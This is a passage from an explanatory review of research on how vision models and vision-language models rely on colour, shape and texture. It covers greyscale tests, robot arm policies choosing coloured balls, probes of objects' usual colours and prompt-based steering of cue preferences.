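Models trained on medical images relied more on colour. The researchers trained ResNet-50 from random weights on medical datasets and rescaled each result so that chance was 0 and accuracy on the original images was 1. Converting the images to greyscale greatly reduced accuracy on most of the datasets, but not on a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy more for aerial and satellite photographs than for images in the other two fields, and removing colour also had a clear effect on them.

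### A robot policy that passes the greyscale test

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images into movements. Vision-language-action models are policies that also receive a written instruction, such as which object to pick up. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) studied how such policies respond to changes in lighting.

The policy SmolVLA was trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its success rate was between 58% and 89%, but a well-chosen spotlight reduced it to zero. A second version was trained on images with random changes to saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness and hue, which could change to any other hue. This version did about as well under the spotlight as in normal light.

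The greyscale results suggest how it managed this:

| Group of tasks | Ordinary policy, colour | Ordinary policy, grey | Augmented policy, colour | Augmented policy, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The ordinary policy seems to rely only on colour, but it was fragile in general. Spotlights with random settings, which left plenty of colour in the picture, reduced its success to between 8% and 22%. A robot has to make many movements in a row, and one bad movement can ruin the attempt. The policy's failure on grey images may therefore be partly due to their unfamiliar look.

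The augmented policy's results are excellent by the standards of a digit classifier. It did equally well with and without colour, so it must have been using shape, position or something else that survives greyscale conversion. LIBERO tasks seldom require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour, so the policy could ignore colour without doing worse.

Watanabe and colleagues then used a real robot arm with two identical balls, one red and one blue, and an instruction specifying which to pick up. They trained new versions of SmolVLA on demonstrations of this task and ran 80 trials with each. Their percentages correspond to these counts in normal light:

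| Training | Success | Failed by taking the wrong ball | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| Random changes, including hue | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| Random changes, with hue fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 |

The policy trained with random hues succeeded 39 times and took the wrong ball 37 times, almost exactly what choosing at random would give. It failed in other ways only four times, so it controlled the arm well but could not reliably choose the right ball. Its training had repeatedly paired the word "red" with a ball of some other hue, so it learned not to use hue to follow the instruction.

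A greyscale test can't detect that a policy ignores colour. Two equally bright balls of different colours look identical in grey, so a policy that acts the same with and without colour can only guess between them. Equal scores on colour and grey images are a good sign when colour is irrelevant, but a warning when some tasks depend on it. The researcher also needs tasks that can only be solved using colour, just as greyscale digits can only be recognised by shape.

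Fixing the hue while changing everything else solved the problem for SmolVLA and kept the policy fairly robust, with 88.8% success on the two-ball task under the spotlight. The method did not help another policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>, to choose the right colour. Without any augmentation, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded 38 times and took the wrong ball 35 times. With the hue fixed, it succeeded 41 times and took the wrong ball 39 times. Random hue changes are therefore not the only way to get a policy that ignores colour. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π<sub>0.5</sub>'s earlier training is the cause.

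### The usual colour of a grey banana

A model that recognises a grey banana may also represent that bananas are usually yellow. Chen and colleagues measured how well their probes could predict an object's usual colour, out of ten, from several models' responses to equalised grey photographs.

The probes scored between 40.2% and 43.8% on five image models of similar size, including 41.5% on a version of CLIP. They scored 43.0% on a larger version of CLIP. Always guessing the most common colour would have scored 14.0%. The probes weren't trained on the kinds of object in the test, so they couldn't just memorise that bananas are yellow. They had to use something that grey bananas share with other yellow things, such as lemons and daffodils.

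After a strawberry recoloured blue was converted to greyscale, probes could not recover the blue, but they could still predict that strawberries are usually red. The colour information therefore came from the kind of object, not from traces of colour left after conversion.

A high greyscale score is still evidence that a model can use features other than colour, because the model can infer an object's usual colour only from the shape, texture or other visible features of the grey image. But greyscale removes colour only from the image, and the model may still use the colour it infers.

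Chen and colleagues also tested three vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The models correctly answered "grey" only 15% to 23% of the time when asked for the colour of the object in a grey picture. When asked for the object's usual colour, Molmo was right 44.5% of the time, mPLUG-Owl 25.6% and PaliGemma 4.1%. The probes scored 43.2% on PaliGemma's internal activations, much better than its own answers.

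The results of these probes depended on which layer was probed. mPLUG-Owl uses CLIP as its image encoder, and further training had reduced the accuracy of object probes on the encoder from 64.4% to 7.0%. Probes could again recover much of the information at the point where the image data enters the language model. A researcher who probed only the encoder could have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the objects.

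### Vision-language models and recoloured objects

Most tests of vision-language models on recoloured objects reverse the roles of shape and colour. The model has to name the object's colour, and the shortcut is to recognise the object and give its usual colour. A model that says a blue strawberry is red has used shape when it should have used colour.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a set of 575 such pictures by changing the hue of each object while keeping its shading and texture. They asked three models either what colour "this" strawberry is or what colour "most" strawberries are:

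| Model | "This", usual colour shown | "This", wrong colour shown | "Most", usual colour shown | "Most", wrong colour shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models named the colour in a picture almost as well when it was wrong for the object as when it was usual. Their main weakness was in the last column, where the picture led them to answer wrongly about strawberries in general.

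A model could get the questions in the third column right by naming the colour in the picture, so that column doesn't prove that the models can recall usual colours. A matched test set has the same weakness. Asking about grey pictures, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Golovanevsky and colleagues also decoded LLaVA-Next's likely answer at each layer. The probability of the usual colour rose in the middle and later layers before the colour in the picture took over, so in at least some of its errors the model had the usual colour available but answered with the one in the picture.

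Later studies adapted these pictures. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) analyses only recoloured objects for which a model correctly names both the colour shown and the usual colour when asked for each. This confirms that the model can identify both colours before the study examines which one it chooses. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) starts from black-and-white pictures and colours them either normally or wrongly. If both versions have artificial colours, signs of editing can't explain a difference in results between them.

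### Using worked examples to separate capability from preference

Some newer models still make mistakes on recoloured objects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Before each question, they showed the model up to 32 other pictures with the right answers, without changing its weights. If a few examples are enough to correct an error, the model could probably already detect the colour but was defaulting to the object's usual colour.

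With 16 examples, accuracy on animals in unusual colours changed as follows for four sizes of Qwen3-VL:

| Model size (parameters) | Unusual colours | Usual colours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | +0.3 points | +6.2 points |
| 8 billion | +6.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 32 billion | +15.3 points | −3.8 points |
| 235 billion | +18.9 points | +2.3 points |

If the examples had only taught the two larger models how to format an answer, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts for both kinds of picture. A second experiment supports the same explanation. Wang and colleagues blocked the parts of the image representation associated with the usual answer, such as those that identified the animal. This raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the colour task by 15.0 points without any examples, and blocking the same amount of the image at random helped less.

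The 4-billion model's result is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to judge the colours or may have ignored the examples. Wang and colleagues found that shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference to the smaller models, which suggests that these models mostly ignored the examples.

Benchmarks of strange scenes provide less precise evidence. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) report that the best model they tested scored about 60% on questions about generated pictures that defy common sense, compared with 96% for people. The pictures include purple lions, but also giant cats and floating pianos, and one picture may break several expectations at once, so the overall score can't show how much of the difficulty came from colour.

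### Changing the preference with a prompt

An ordinary image classifier's reliance on shape or texture is fixed for a given image, but a vision-language model's can depend on the question. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested this on shape–texture conflict images. With a neutral question, most models followed shape in about 53% to 74% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Changing the wording could lower this share to 49% or raise it to 72%, with little effect on how often the model recognised one of the two objects. People also follow such instructions only partly. In the original experiment with these images, people told to ignore shape still followed it about 70% of the time.

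*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) covers seven kinds of conflict between cues. One of them puts the brightness pattern of a different object into each colour channel, so a picture might overlay a red dog, a green chair and a blue boat. All three cues are shapes, and the model's answer shows which channel it follows.

With a neutral question, people chose the green object 71% of the time, the red one 20% and the blue one 9%. Every model also chose green most often and blue least often, though by smaller margins. The usual greyscale formula weights the three colours in the same order.

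The researchers then searched automatically for the prompt that best directed each model to a chosen cue. The results for Qwen3.5-9B show how much the effect varied:

| Cue to follow | Neutral prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right half of the picture | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| Word written over the picture | 12.0% | 98.5% |
| Object in the background | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Object in the blue channel | 20.3% | 29.0% |
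| Object in the red channel | 32.6% | 33.0% |

Probes help to explain the difference. At the best layer, they identified the objects in the two halves of a picture with 96% to 99% accuracy, but the objects in the three colour channels with at most 49%. That is well above the 6% expected from guessing among 16 classes, but it still leaves the language model with poor information about the objects. The model's apparent, persistent preference for green is therefore partly due to limited capability.

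To get past this limit, the researchers trained small sets of extra inputs for the image-processing part of two models. With these inputs, InternVL3.5-8B could be made to favour any chosen channel in 90% to 93% of the answers that named an object in the picture, but 12% to 28% of all its answers named an object that wasn't there.

Five worked examples had almost no effect on which colour channel the models followed, and they rarely helped with the other conflicts. These results seem to contradict the gains that Wang and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in model size and task. The models given examples in the channel experiment had at most about 12 billion parameters, a range in which Wang and colleagues also found small gains. Naming the colour of one clearly visible animal is also much easier than separating three objects that occupy the same pixels.
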